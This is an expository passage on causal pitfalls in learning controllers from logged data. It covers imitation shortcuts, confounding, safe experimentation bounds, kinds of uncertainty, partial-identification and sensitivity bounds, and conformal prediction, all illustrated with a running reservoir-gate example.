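In the braking example, the repeating rule is at least wrong in 5% of rows, so a learner with enough data could find something better. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a case where the shortcut fits perfectly. A large robot model proposes an action $a_b$. When it goes wrong, a human operator takes over and performs $a_h$ instead. A small add-on network then learns a correction from these takeovers, and its training target is the difference

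$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b.$$

An add-on that receives the proposed action as an input can cancel it exactly. Suppose the large model proposes moving the robot 10 mm to the right and the operator moves it 7 mm. The add-on's target is the difference, −3 mm, which it can produce by subtracting the 10 and predicting the 7 from the camera images. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the add-on may be any function of its inputs, learning the correction is mathematically the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch. The large model's proposal cancels out of the final action, and the model's skill is lost.

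The add-on that corrects the large model's actions received only the size of the proposed movement, not the proposed action itself. In a simulated task of placing a flexible pad, the large model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts alone and 95.0% with the add-on. When the add-on also received the proposed action, success fell to 40.0%, worse than with no correction.

Guo and colleagues write that no amount of data removes this shortcut. This is true of the equivalence they proved, but the failure also depends on the add-on being small and having few takeovers to learn from. If the add-on were large enough and had enough takeovers, a clone of the operator would be a good controller.

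### Is the trouble causal at all?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) rejects the causal diagnosis and attributes these failures to covariate shift, the mismatch between the inputs in the log and those a new policy meets in use. A small mistake changes the next input, which makes another mistake more likely. If a policy errs on 1% of steps and a run has 100 steps, we might expect one mistake. In the worst case, an early mistake takes the policy to states the expert never visited, and it keeps making mistakes for the rest of the run.

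One argument against a causal explanation is that the experiments of de Haan and colleagues have no unmeasured confounder, because the previous state and action are both available. If the log covers every combination of inputs and the network can represent the expert's rule, cloning recovers that rule once there is enough data. On this view, a policy relies on its previous action because the data are limited or the network cannot represent the expert's rule.

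Spencer and colleagues tested plain cloning with 25 expert demonstrations on seven standard control tasks. It matched the expert's perfect score of 500 on balancing a pole, and scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 on a hopping robot. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and report reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks.

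Switching on the brake light on an empty road cannot settle the dispute. If the car brakes, the policy relies on the light, but both diagnoses predict that. Two other observations are more informative:

- If more data and a more flexible network remove the failure, the expert's reasons were in the log all along. A hidden reason would leave an error that doesn't shrink.
- If the log covers the states that the policy reaches, Spencer and colleagues can correct the shift by running the policy in a simulator and giving more weight to the expert's rows from those states. This doesn't require asking the expert anything new. It would not restore a reason that nobody recorded.

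The evidence favours Spencer and colleagues on the tasks where the experimenters had only added a recorded action to the inputs. They accept that an unrecorded cause would lead to poor performance even with infinite data. A clone trained on dam operators who received forecasts by telephone has this problem.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) analyses such a case. A driver brakes according to how well the tyres grip the road, but the log contains only a noisy indication of grip, such as wheel slip. Cloning from that indication is sensible as long as nothing changes. In a car with different sensors, the clone is biased no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on. Leaving out the measurement can also bias the clone.

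They propose a different target, the action the driver would choose most often if somebody set the recorded state from outside. A log can determine this target under certain conditions. One is that the measurement is unrelated to the recorded states once the grip is known. Nobody can confirm this condition from the log, because the log does not contain the grip.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

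Hidden reasons cause a further problem when the same model both predicts and acts. A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item in a series from all the earlier ones. Designers can train one on a log of alternating actions and observations, then use it as a controller by carrying out the actions it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this goes wrong if the model treats its own past actions the way it treats the expert's.

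In the two-entry reservoir log, 69% of the open-gate days were storm days, because the operators had heard the forecast. When the operators open the gate, a model should raise its probability of a storm from 20% to 69%, but if the model opens the gate itself, without a forecast, the probability should stay at 20%. A model that uses the same calculation in both cases treats its own action as evidence about the weather, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

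They write $\theta$ for what the expert knows and the learner does not. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second omits $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence that the choice of action would provide if an expert had made it, but keeps the evidence from the action's consequences.

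Their test problem has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose that a model trained on this expert's play picks machine 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that machine 3 is the best changes as follows:

| | At the start | After choosing machine 3 | After winning nothing |
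|---|---|---|---|
| Own action treated as evidence | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Own action treated as an intervention | 20% | 20% | 8% |

If the model wrongly treats its own actions as evidence, a loss on machine 3 raises its confidence in that machine. It then has a 27% chance of picking machine 3 again, compared with 14% under the correct update. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The version with the wrong update settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, while the other moved towards the best machine in all three.

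The error is negligible if the observations soon reveal what the expert knew. If a river gauge showed every storm before the gate had to move, the two updates would agree. Conventional control design also avoids the error, because engineers treat the action as an input set from outside rather than a random variable to learn from.

A sequence model can learn the correct update if an expert is available during training. The model acts, its own action goes into the history, and the expert then shows what they would have done at that point. Interactive remedies for covariate shift use a similar procedure, but there a model that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from it. With a hidden $\theta$, a model trained only on recorded data remains biased however flexible it is and however much data it has.

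A log cannot replace the expert. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording shows what followed a different action. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help either, because the operators may have chosen that action after seeing a different forecast. Ortega and colleagues point out that this holds even for a log containing every possible sequence. In 2021 they described learning from such a log as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden factor.

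## What experiments can settle, and when safety forbids them

Designers need no assumptions about what the operators knew if somebody can choose the actions at random.

### Why a coin toss removes confounding

In the reservoir log with two entries per day, the open gate looked about six times as dangerous as the closed one, because the operators opened it ahead of storms. Suppose that the designers instead toss a coin every morning for 10,000 days and open the gate on heads. Storms still come on 20% of days, but the coin has no connection with the forecast:

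| Weather and gate | Days | Dangerous days |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, open | 1,000 | 300 |
| Storm, closed | 1,000 | 600 |
| Dry, open | 4,000 | 40 |
| Dry, closed | 4,000 | 80 |

Danger now occurs on 340 of the 5,000 open-gate days (6.8%) and 680 of the 5,000 closed-gate days (13.6%). These rates equal the probabilities of danger under $do(\text{open})$ and $do(\text{closed})$, and the designers can calculate them without a weather column.

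To see why, write $s$ for the weather and $u$ for the gate. The probability of any combination is $P(s)\,P(u\mid s)\,P(\text{danger}\mid s,u)$, and the operators' habits affect only the middle factor. The coin replaces it with $P(u)$, which doesn't depend on $s$. The open-gate days then have the usual mix of weather, so

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{open}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{danger}\mid s,\text{open}) = P(\text{danger}\mid do(\text{open})).$$

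The same argument covers every other hidden factor, including those that nobody has thought of, because the coin is independent of all of them.

But the coin leaves the gate shut before half the storms, so danger follows on 10.2% of days during the experiment, compared with 8.1% under the operators. If the days are independent, the designers need about 300 days with each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the settings. That would add about a dozen dangerous days, which a dam's owner would probably refuse to accept.

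### Designed experiments on a robot arm

In most plants, an experimenter cannot set the state variables directly, as the coin set the gate, and can only steer them through the inputs. Baumann, Solowjow and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal Structure in Dynamical Systems*, describe a method for finding out which variables affect which under this restriction:

1. Drive the plant with a varied input and fit an ordinary model to the data. This model will usually contain spurious links.
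2. To test whether one variable affects another, plan two experiments that differ only in the starting value of the first variable. To test an input, vary only that input.
3. Use the fitted model to pick starting points for which it predicts a large difference. For example, if $x_1(t+1) = x_1(t)\,x_2(t)$, then $x_2$ affects $x_1$, but no experiment that starts at $x_1=0$ will show it.
4. Steer the plant to the starting points, run both experiments several times, and compare the trajectories of the second variable. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if the two sets of trajectories have the same distribution.
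5. Refit the model without the link, and simulate the experiments to see how large a discrepancy noise alone would cause. If the measured discrepancy is below this threshold, delete the link.

They proved that, with exact steering and unlimited repetitions, the discrepancy is zero if and only if the first variable has no influence on the second. The fitted model can have the wrong causal structure, but it must be good enough that step 3 avoids uninformative starting points.

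In a test of the method on four joints of a robot arm, each joint had its own motor command and should have moved independently of the others. But the first model, fitted to 30 seconds of movement, linked every joint to every other joint and to every command. For example, it gave joint 3's angle a weight of 0.754 when predicting joint 1's next angle.

Eight experiments, each repeated ten times, removed all the spurious links. The discrepancy was 0.04 between each command and its own joint, and less than $10^{-11}$ for every other pair. The thresholds lay between about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$. Baumann and colleagues then refitted the model to the original data using only the remaining links. They tested both models on a movement that began with joint 3 near its limit, a position missing from the original data. The refitted model predicted joint 1 closely, while the first model's predictions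 were far off.

This method suits a robot arm unusually well because its sensors have little noise and experimenters can return the arm to the same posture as often as they like. With a river, they cannot recreate an earlier flow to repeat an experiment. Analysis cannot make up for a missing experiment. Chen (2026) notes in *Wide Learning* that no processing of the results can distinguish two possible worlds if every available experiment gives the same distribution of observations in both.

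### What robust performance implies

Designers who cannot run every experiment might hope to infer from a controller's success that it has learned the right causal structure. Control theory has an old result of this kind, the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often summarise as "every good controller must have a model of its system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem itself is much weaker, and proved a more precise one. It concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a utility, and it has five premises:

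1. A causal model with finitely many variables describes the environment, and these include all common causes. The agent need not observe them all. The utility is a known function of the decision and some of the variables.
2. The decision does not affect any variable that the utility depends on. A flood warning meets this condition, because it doesn't change the river, but opening a gate does not.
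3. The best decision depends on the environment, so at least one change in the environment would alter it.
4. The agent performs well under a large set of shifts. A shift may replace a variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant, or hide some of the agent's observations. The set also includes every random mixture of such changes, on every variable. The agent receives a description of the shift, and its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible under that shift. The regret must never exceed a limit $\delta$.
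5. The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as those where effects cancel exactly.

If all five hold, an observer can use the agent's policies alone to calculate an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model is exact when $\delta = 0$, and for small $\delta$ its error grows in proportion to $\delta$. The model may omit some weak causal links.

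The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a flood warning costs 1 and a flood without a warning costs 10, while a flood after a warning costs nothing extra. The agent should warn whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 10%. An experimenter hides the agent's observations and tells it that there will be a storm with probability $\alpha$, and that otherwise something will prevent any flood. If a storm causes a flood with probability $p$, the overall probability of a flood is $\alpha p$. If an optimal agent starts to warn at $\alpha = 0.25$, then $p = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4$. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between 0.225 and 0.275, so the estimate of $p$ could be anywhere between 0.36 and 0.44. Other pairs of interventions give the remaining probabilities, including those for variables the agent never observes.

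Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under known shifts.

### Why a log cannot certify a robust agent

The fourth premise requires good performance under shifts, most of which did not occur during recording. A good score on the log cannot establish this, because the reservoirs with and without storms produced the same log but required opposite decisions.

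Designers could query a trained policy about hypothetical shifts and infer a model from its responses. In the flood-warning example they might obtain $p=0.4$, but this is correct only if the agent's regret is low, and checking that requires knowing how often storms cause floods. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that the calculation assumes unlimited exact queries to the policy, and that a version for finite samples remains an open problem. The theorem also does not show whether the agent contains the model in any recognisable form.

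The theorem is more useful as a warning for designers who have only a log. Richens and Everitt conclude that if the training data do not identify the causal model, no agent can learn it from those data, so no agent can be reliably robust to all the shifts. A better algorithm or a larger network would not change this.

Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, objects that the second premise restricts the theorem to very few real tasks. Even a garden sprinkler violates it, because watering changes the dampness of the lawn, which the utility measures. Richens and Everitt had expected they could drop this premise, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their version covers agents that act repeatedly and observe only part of the state, as most controllers do.

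Other extensions consider agents that face a variety of goals rather than shifts in the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that observes the whole state and performs well on enough multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to partly observed environments and to agents that randomise, although the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showed that under partial observation such agents also need a form of memory. All of these results assume that the agent is competent across a wide range of situations, and a log cannot establish that competence.

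### Evidence before commitment

A controller that learns while it operates can run its own experiments, as long as they are safe. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, asks whether safe experiments can provide enough evidence. In his setting, a single policy must keep the probability of any safety violation over $T$ steps below a limit $\eta$, whichever of the plausible models is true. He compares the policy's total reward with that of an oracle, a hypothetical controller that knows the true model and must also operate safely.

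Commitment is the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if a particular alternative model were true. For example, a driver who enters a bend too fast for an icy road has committed to the road being dry. The feel of the tyres in the bend would show whether the road is icy, but by then it is too late to slow down.

Precommitment information is the most evidence any safe policy can collect before the result of that action arrives. Saligrama measures it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the records the two models would produce. This divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 nat corresponds to a typical ratio of about 2.7 to 1.

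His main example is a device that heats up when it works. At each step the controller chooses a power $u$ between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of $u$. The step uses up $\theta u^2$ of the device's thermal headroom, which must never fall below zero, and a sensor then reads $\theta u$ plus random noise. Here $\theta$ is the wear, which the controller cannot see. It is 0 for a healthy device and 1 for a worn one. Let the initial headroom be 2 and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. The limit on safe evidence then follows in three steps:

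1. On a worn device, the squares of all the actions may add up to at most 2. The first action that takes the sum above 2 is the commitment.
2. An action $u$ shifts the average reading by $u$ if the device is worn and not at all if it is healthy. This provides $u^2/2$ nats of evidence.
3. All the actions before commitment together therefore provide at most $2/2 = 1$ nat.

Saligrama sets the permitted risk at $\eta = 1/T^2$, which is one in a million for $T = 1{,}000$ steps. A policy may then commit on a worn device at most once in a million runs, but it should commit on nearly every healthy device. His bound implies that some loss is unavoidable until the evidence reaches $2\ln T - \ln 2$, or about 13.1 nats in this case.

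Waiting does not help, because at zero power the sensor reads pure noise whether or not the device is worn. Many small actions are no better than a few large ones, because evidence and heat both grow with $u^2$. A longer horizon makes the problem worse, since a million steps would require about 27 nats of evidence and safe actions would still supply only 1.

On a healthy device, the oracle runs at full power and earns 1,000. A controller that never commits can earn at most $\sqrt{2\times 1000}$, or about 45, by using a power of 0.045 at every step. With $I$ nats of evidence, the probability that a safe controller never commits on a healthy device is at least

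$$\tfrac12 e^{-I} - \eta,$$

which is about 18% for $I = 1$. However good its design, the controller therefore loses on average at least 18% of the gap of 955, or about 176. This is the simplified form of the bound. With the same numbers, the exact inequality in Saligrama's theorem raises the probability to about 90% and the loss to about 864.

The loss can also occur in more complex systems. Saligrama proved a similar result for a linear plant with a quadratic cost, where the controller is not told which of two inputs uses up a hidden safety margin. Even with perfect measurements of the regulated state, the controller's loss grows in proportion to the horizon.

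The loss depends on the strict safety rule. If the rule allows a limited number of violations, instead of requiring the probability of even one to be tiny, the theorem no longer applies, and nearly optimal learning is sometimes possible. Allowing violations might be acceptable for a cheap device that can overheat a few times, but not for a dam.

### Changing the experiment

No estimation method can extract more than 1 nat of evidence from the device, but a different device or sensor can provide more. If the headroom recovers by 0.1 at every step, the evidence a controller can safely gather over 1,000 steps rises to 51 nats. The controller could then pass the threshold after about a quarter of the horizon and run at full power for the rest.

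A sensor that measures the headroom itself also removes the limit. Suppose the controller uses power until a worn device would have lost half its headroom, and then stops. From then on, the reading averages 2 if the device is healthy and 1 if it is worn. Each further reading adds half a nat at no risk, so the controller can simply wait for the 28 or so readings it needs.

Limited evidence can also support a partial decision. In another of Saligrama's simulations, a disturbance affects one of eight components, and the controller has 36 safe rounds to identify which one, with one noisy check per round. It rules out a component only when the evidence is very strong, then divides its efforts among the rest. On average, 3.62 components remained, and the reward per step was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a controller that kept all eight and 1 for the oracle.

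### When the safe action is the informative one

Saligrama also gives conditions under which a safe controller catches up with the oracle. The unknown quantity must stay fixed, and there must be a safe, informative experiment that returns the plant to a state from which the controller can repeat it. The rewards must be bounded, and the loss from a cautious estimate must shrink as the estimate approaches the truth.

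His example is a vehicle that repeatedly drives towards a wall and has to stop before reaching it. The controller chooses the initial speed $v$, which is also its reward, and then brakes as hard as it can. With braking strength $\theta$, the vehicle stops after $v^2/2\theta$, so the highest safe speed from a distance $D$ is $\sqrt{2D\theta}$. Braking hard keeps the vehicle safe, and the deceleration provides a noisy measurement of $\theta$. Each run adds the same amount of information without using anything up.

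In the simulation, $D$ is 1 and the true $\theta$ is 1, but the controller is given only that $\theta$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. It starts at 1.0, the speed that is safe if $\theta$ is 0.5, while the oracle drives at 1.41. After each run, the controller calculates a range that contains $\theta$ with very high probability and uses the lower end to pick its next speed. Its total loss grows roughly as the square root of the number of runs, so the loss per run shrinks towards zero. The controller never hit the wall in 20,000 simulated sequences of 5,000 runs each, although the guarantee comes from the proof and not from the simulations.

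A controller that used its best estimate of $\theta$ instead of the cautious one would be unsafe. The estimate is too high half the time, however many runs it is based on, and whenever it is too high, the vehicle hits the wall. By the eleventh run, the probability of at least one collision would be about 82%. More data would only make the later collisions gentler.

The proof covers only a single unknown number for which the safe direction of error is known. For example, it is safer to assume that brakes are too weak than too strong. In general, plenty of safe evidence is not enough, because the controller also needs a safe way to move to the better policy after identifying it.

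### Staged deployment

Engineers often give a controller more authority after each trouble-free period, but even a long period without trouble can provide almost no evidence. A thousand uneventful steps within the worn device's limits provide at most 1 nat of evidence, while a few dozen braking runs can justify a large increase in speed.

Before each stage, the designers can identify the first action that would leave no safe fallback under some model they have not ruled out. They can then calculate how much evidence the current stage will supply before that action. If the evidence is insufficient, extending the stage may not help, and they need a better sensor, a safety margin that recovers, or a permanent limit on the controller's authority.

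At the reservoir, a first stage could toss the coin only on dry days with the water low, when the operators have time to correct a mistake. Such trials would measure how much water the gate releases at low levels and, eventually, the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance of danger. They would not measure the effect in storms, where opening the gate lowers the danger from 60% to 30%. To measure that directly, the operators would have to leave the gate shut as a storm arrived, and by the time they saw the result, it might be too late to open it.

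## The uncertainty that more data does not remove

When the experiment that would settle a question is too dangerous to run, a controller's designers have to work with the remaining uncertainty. At the reservoir, a log of three hundred years instead of thirty would remove only some of that uncertainty.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Estimation error is the difference between a figure computed from the log and the value it would have with unlimited rows. In the two-entry log, danger followed on 21.1% of the 2,600 open-gate days. If the days are independent, that figure is accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points, and ten times as many rows would reduce the margin to 0.5 points.

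More data does not remove the uncertainty caused by chance in the plant. Designers might know that opening the gate ahead of a storm still leads to danger 30% of the time, but they cannot tell from this whether it will do so in the next storm. More rows would only make the 30% estimate more precise.

Non-identifiability is uncertainty about which model is correct when several imply the same log. For example, the reservoir models with and without storms imply the same log, but the probability of danger under $do(\text{open})$ is 6.8% with storms and 21.1% without.

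The last kind of uncertainty concerns events and mechanisms that the model has no variable for, such as the failure of a dam upstream. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this ontological uncertainty, and gives "deep" and "Knightian" uncertainty as other names for much the same thing.

| Kind | Effect of more rows of the same kind | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Shrinks, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ | Rows that vary the action more |
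| Chance in the plant | None | A sensor or forecast that shows the source of the chance |
| Non-identifiability | None | An experiment, a different source of data, or an assumption |
| Outside the model | Unpredictable, since a surprising row may expose a missing variable | A wider model, or a safety margin |

### The terms aleatoric and epistemic

Most machine-learning research divides uncertainty into only two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Non-identifiability does not fit this scheme, because it is a lack of knowledge that more data of the same kind would not remove.

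Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual definition as uncertainty that more data removes. Suppose that an unseen fair coin determines every result in region 1 of a plant, while the results in region 0 are random and unrelated to the coin. The log contains only region 0, and the designers want to predict a result in region 1. Anyone who knew how the coin had landed could predict that result with certainty, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the coin and the result, which is one bit here. It stays at one bit however long the log becomes, but a single measurement in region 1 reduces it to zero. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that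 only data from another source removes.

More data can even increase the epistemic measure. Young's example has a hidden coin, an unrelated random result, and a sensor that shows whether the two match. Before anyone reads the sensor, knowing how the coin landed would not help to predict the result, so the one bit of uncertainty counts as aleatoric. After the reading, knowing how the coin landed would be enough to work out the result, so the total uncertainty is still one bit but now counts as epistemic.

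Designers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on one log and measuring how much they disagree. Young proved that when training leads every network to the best available predictor, the disagreement goes to zero even if the true epistemic uncertainty does not. In the accompanying experiments, the disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed flat. Ten networks trained on the two-entry log would all learn that danger follows an open gate on 21.1% of days, but their agreement would be no evidence about what happens when a new controller opens the gate.

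The line between chance and ignorance also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random unless somebody knows the coin's physical state. Similarly, a storm is chance to designers with a two-entry log, but the operators, who had a telephone, could partly foresee it.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) identifies four different quantities that researchers have treated as aleatoric, including the randomness in the training data and the uncertainty a model would have after unlimited data. It proposes defining uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the smallest loss that a decision-maker can expect under their present beliefs. The reducible part is the expected fall in that loss after new data. With squared error as the loss, this uncertainty is the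 variance. The proposal is useful in practice for controllers because it requires designers to say which new data they mean.

### Worst-case limits from the reservoir log

Even when an effect is not identifiable, the log can rule out some values. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski published a way to calculate which ones, and Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, extended it to sequences of actions. Applied to the two-entry log, it takes three steps:

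1. The gate was open on 26% of days. Those days show directly what an open gate led to, and the dangerous ones make up 5.48% of the whole log.
2. On the other 74% of days the gate was closed, so nobody saw what opening it would have done. At best, none of those days would have been dangerous, and at worst, all of them.
3. The probability of danger under $do(\text{open})$ is therefore at least 5.48% and at most $5.48 + 74 = 79.48\%$.

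The same steps for $do(\text{closed})$ give a range of 2.64% to $2.64 + 26 = 28.64\%$. The true values in the reservoir with storms, 6.8% and 13.6%, lie inside these ranges.

The width of each range is the share of days the operators did something else. With 10,000 independent rows, sampling error shifts each end by less than one percentage point. Unlimited rows would remove that error but leave the widths at 74 and 26 points. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow such ranges without further assumptions, because each end is the true value in some possible world that produces the same data. For the true value to be 79.48%, for instance, opening the gate would have to lead to danger on every day the operators kept it closed.

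Let $\Delta$ be the danger under $do(\text{open})$ minus the danger under $do(\text{closed})$. Subtracting the opposite ends of the two ranges gives

$$-\big[P(\text{open, safe}) + P(\text{closed, danger})\big] \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; P(\text{open, danger}) + P(\text{closed, safe}),$$

which here runs from −23.16 to +76.84 percentage points. The left side can never be positive and the right side can never be negative, so the range includes zero for every possible log. It is also always 100 points wide, because the four probabilities add up to 1. Without an assumption, recorded data never show which of two actions is safer.

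The range is wider for a sequence of actions, because its width is one minus the share of records in which the operators took the whole sequence. If they had closed the gate on 74% of days, with each day's decision independent of the others, the gate would have stayed closed throughout only 12% of weeks, and the range for a closed week would be 88 points wide. Cornish and colleagues obtain narrower ranges by restricting the question to particular circumstances. For example, the operators may nearly always have kept the gate closed in weeks when the river stayed low, which would make the range for those weeks narrow.

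### Assuming a limit on hidden confounding

Designers can assume a limit on hidden confounding, rather than assuming there is none or allowing any amount. In sensitivity analysis, they calculate how the conclusion changes as they raise that limit. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses a limit $\Gamma$ that extends work by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. $\Gamma$ is the largest factor by which hidden information may change the odds of an action when the recorded history is the same. If $\Gamma = 1$, hidden information had no influence on the action. As $\Gamma$ grows toward infinity, the results approach Manski's ranges.

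For one yes-or-no decision, the limit implies that the odds of danger with the gate open differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ between the days when the operators opened it and the days when they did not. On the open-gate days those odds were 548 to 2,052. Multiplying and dividing them by $\Gamma$ gives a range for what they would have been on the closed-gate days, and averaging over all days gives a range for $do(\text{open})$. The range for $do(\text{closed})$ follows in the same way.

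| Assumed limit $\Gamma$ | Danger under do(open) | Danger under do(closed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 14.2% to 31.2% | 3.1% to 4.4% |
| 5 | 9.2% to 47.8% | 2.8% to 6.7% |
| 7.2 | 8.1% to 54.2% | 2.8% to 8.1% |
| 81 | 5.7% to 76.2% | 2.7% to 22.1% |
| No limit | 5.5% to 79.5% | 2.6% to 28.6% |

An analyst who ignores confounding concludes that the open gate is more dangerous. This conclusion is false, but the analysis supports it at every limit up to about 7.2, where the two ranges meet, and a designer might find such a high figure reassuring. The operators open the gate before 90% of storms (odds of 9 to 1) and on 10% of dry days (odds of 1 to 9), so the true factor is 81.

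The result therefore depends on choosing a realistic limit. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) recommends measuring how strongly a recorded factor, such as a patient's age, affects the choice of treatment, then asking whether an unrecorded one could plausibly matter as much. This would probably mislead at the reservoir, because the forecast was the operators' main reason for opening the gate and no recorded variable influenced them to a similar degree. Asking the operators would be better, and Namkoong and colleagues likewise suggest consulting the doctors who made the decisions.

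Even modest limits can change a recommendation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an analysis of intensive-care records of sepsis patients in which limits between 1.4 and 2.5 shifted the recommended treatment from fluids towards drugs that raise blood pressure.

### When every decision is confounded

Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on simulated sepsis patients who receive up to five rounds of treatment. They compared policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Hidden illnesses influenced that first decision, and the staff then followed standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The true factor in the simulated records was 5, and the method could show that giving antibiotics was better under every assumed limit up to 5.6. A simpler bound could show this only up to 1.75.

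When Namkoong and colleagues generated records with no confounding, the same conclusion held only up to 1.7, rather than 5.6. This is probably because confounding in this simulation exaggerates the benefit of antibiotics, which makes the conclusion look more robust. The false conclusion about the gate held up to 7.2 for the same reason.

If hidden information can affect every decision, its small effects multiply across decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a toy example, adapted here to a month of daily decisions. A hidden factor makes half of all months go well and half go badly, whatever the operators do. It also makes the operators choose action 1 on 55% of days in good months and 45% in bad ones, which corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of only about 1.5. Yet among months in which they chose action 1 on all 30 days, good months outnumber bad ones by about 412 to 1. An analyst with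 unlimited data would conclude that always choosing action 1 succeeds more than 99% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the bounds stop being informative at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5 when every decision may be confounded, and above five when only a single decision may be. The 1.5 can only be a rough guide, since the bias grows exponentially with the number of decisions. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves that for any $\Gamma$ above 1, no estimator is guaranteed to approach a policy's true value as the data accumulate. The proof uses two models that produce the same records but give the same policy different values.

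A sepsis patient's first treatment may well be the only confounded one, but the dam's operators could hear a new forecast every day. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates bounds for controllers that run indefinitely, assuming that the hidden factor at each step is unrelated to the past once the current state is known. That assumption would be doubtful at the reservoir, because one spell of wet weather can influence several weeks of forecasts.

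### Moving a policy to another dam

Data from a different source can remove non-identifiability that more rows from the same source cannot. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines logs from several places to learn a policy for a new one.

The simplest case has no hidden confounding. Suppose the designers of a new dam want to know how often a closed gate would lead to danger. A log from a similar dam on a drier river shows danger in 20% of wet weeks and 1% of dry weeks when the gate is closed. A second log, from a dam with different gates, shows that 40% of weeks are wet on a river like the new dam's. Combining the two logs gives $0.4 \times 20\% + 0.6 \times 1\% = 8.6\%$, a figure that appears in neither.

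With hidden confounding, Liao and colleagues also need variables that carry extra information. One type is an instrument, which affects the action and influences the outcome only through that action. Random jamming of a gate would be an example. Another type is a proxy, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden factor. If these variables are informative enough and each log shares the right mechanism with the new site, the effect becomes identifiable. Only estimation error then remains, and in the simplest one-step version the policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of rows. Liao and colleagues choose the policy pessimistically to allow for that error, but this does not protect against a false assumption about what the dams have in common. If that assumption is false, more rows would give a more precise estimate of the wrong effect.

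### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction puts a range around the output of any model, however poor the model is. For tomorrow's water level and a target of 90%, the basic version works as follows:

1. Fit the model to part of the log.
2. Calculate the size of its error on each of $n$ other days, called calibration days.
3. Sort these errors and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. With 999 days this is the 900th smallest. Call it $e$.
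4. For a new day, report the model's prediction plus or minus $e$.

The range then contains the true level with a probability of at least 90%, provided only that the calibration days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new day's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among the sorted errors, so the chance that it falls in the first 900 is 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the range will then be wide.

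The 90% is an average over all days. Suppose the reservoir was nearly full on one day in ten, and that the ranges contain the true level on 95% of ordinary days but only 45% of nearly full ones. The average is $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$, even though the ranges miss the true level on more than half of the nearly full days. If a new controller keeps the reservoir nearly full on half of all days, the average drops to 70%, because the new days are not exchangeable with the old ones.

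Designers can calibrate separately on nearly full days, which guarantees average coverage within that group if new days in the group are still exchangeable with old ones. With $n$ calibration days, a finite range can guarantee at most $n/(n+1)$ coverage, so 99% coverage takes at least 99 days. With only three recorded floods, the guarantee can be at most 75%.

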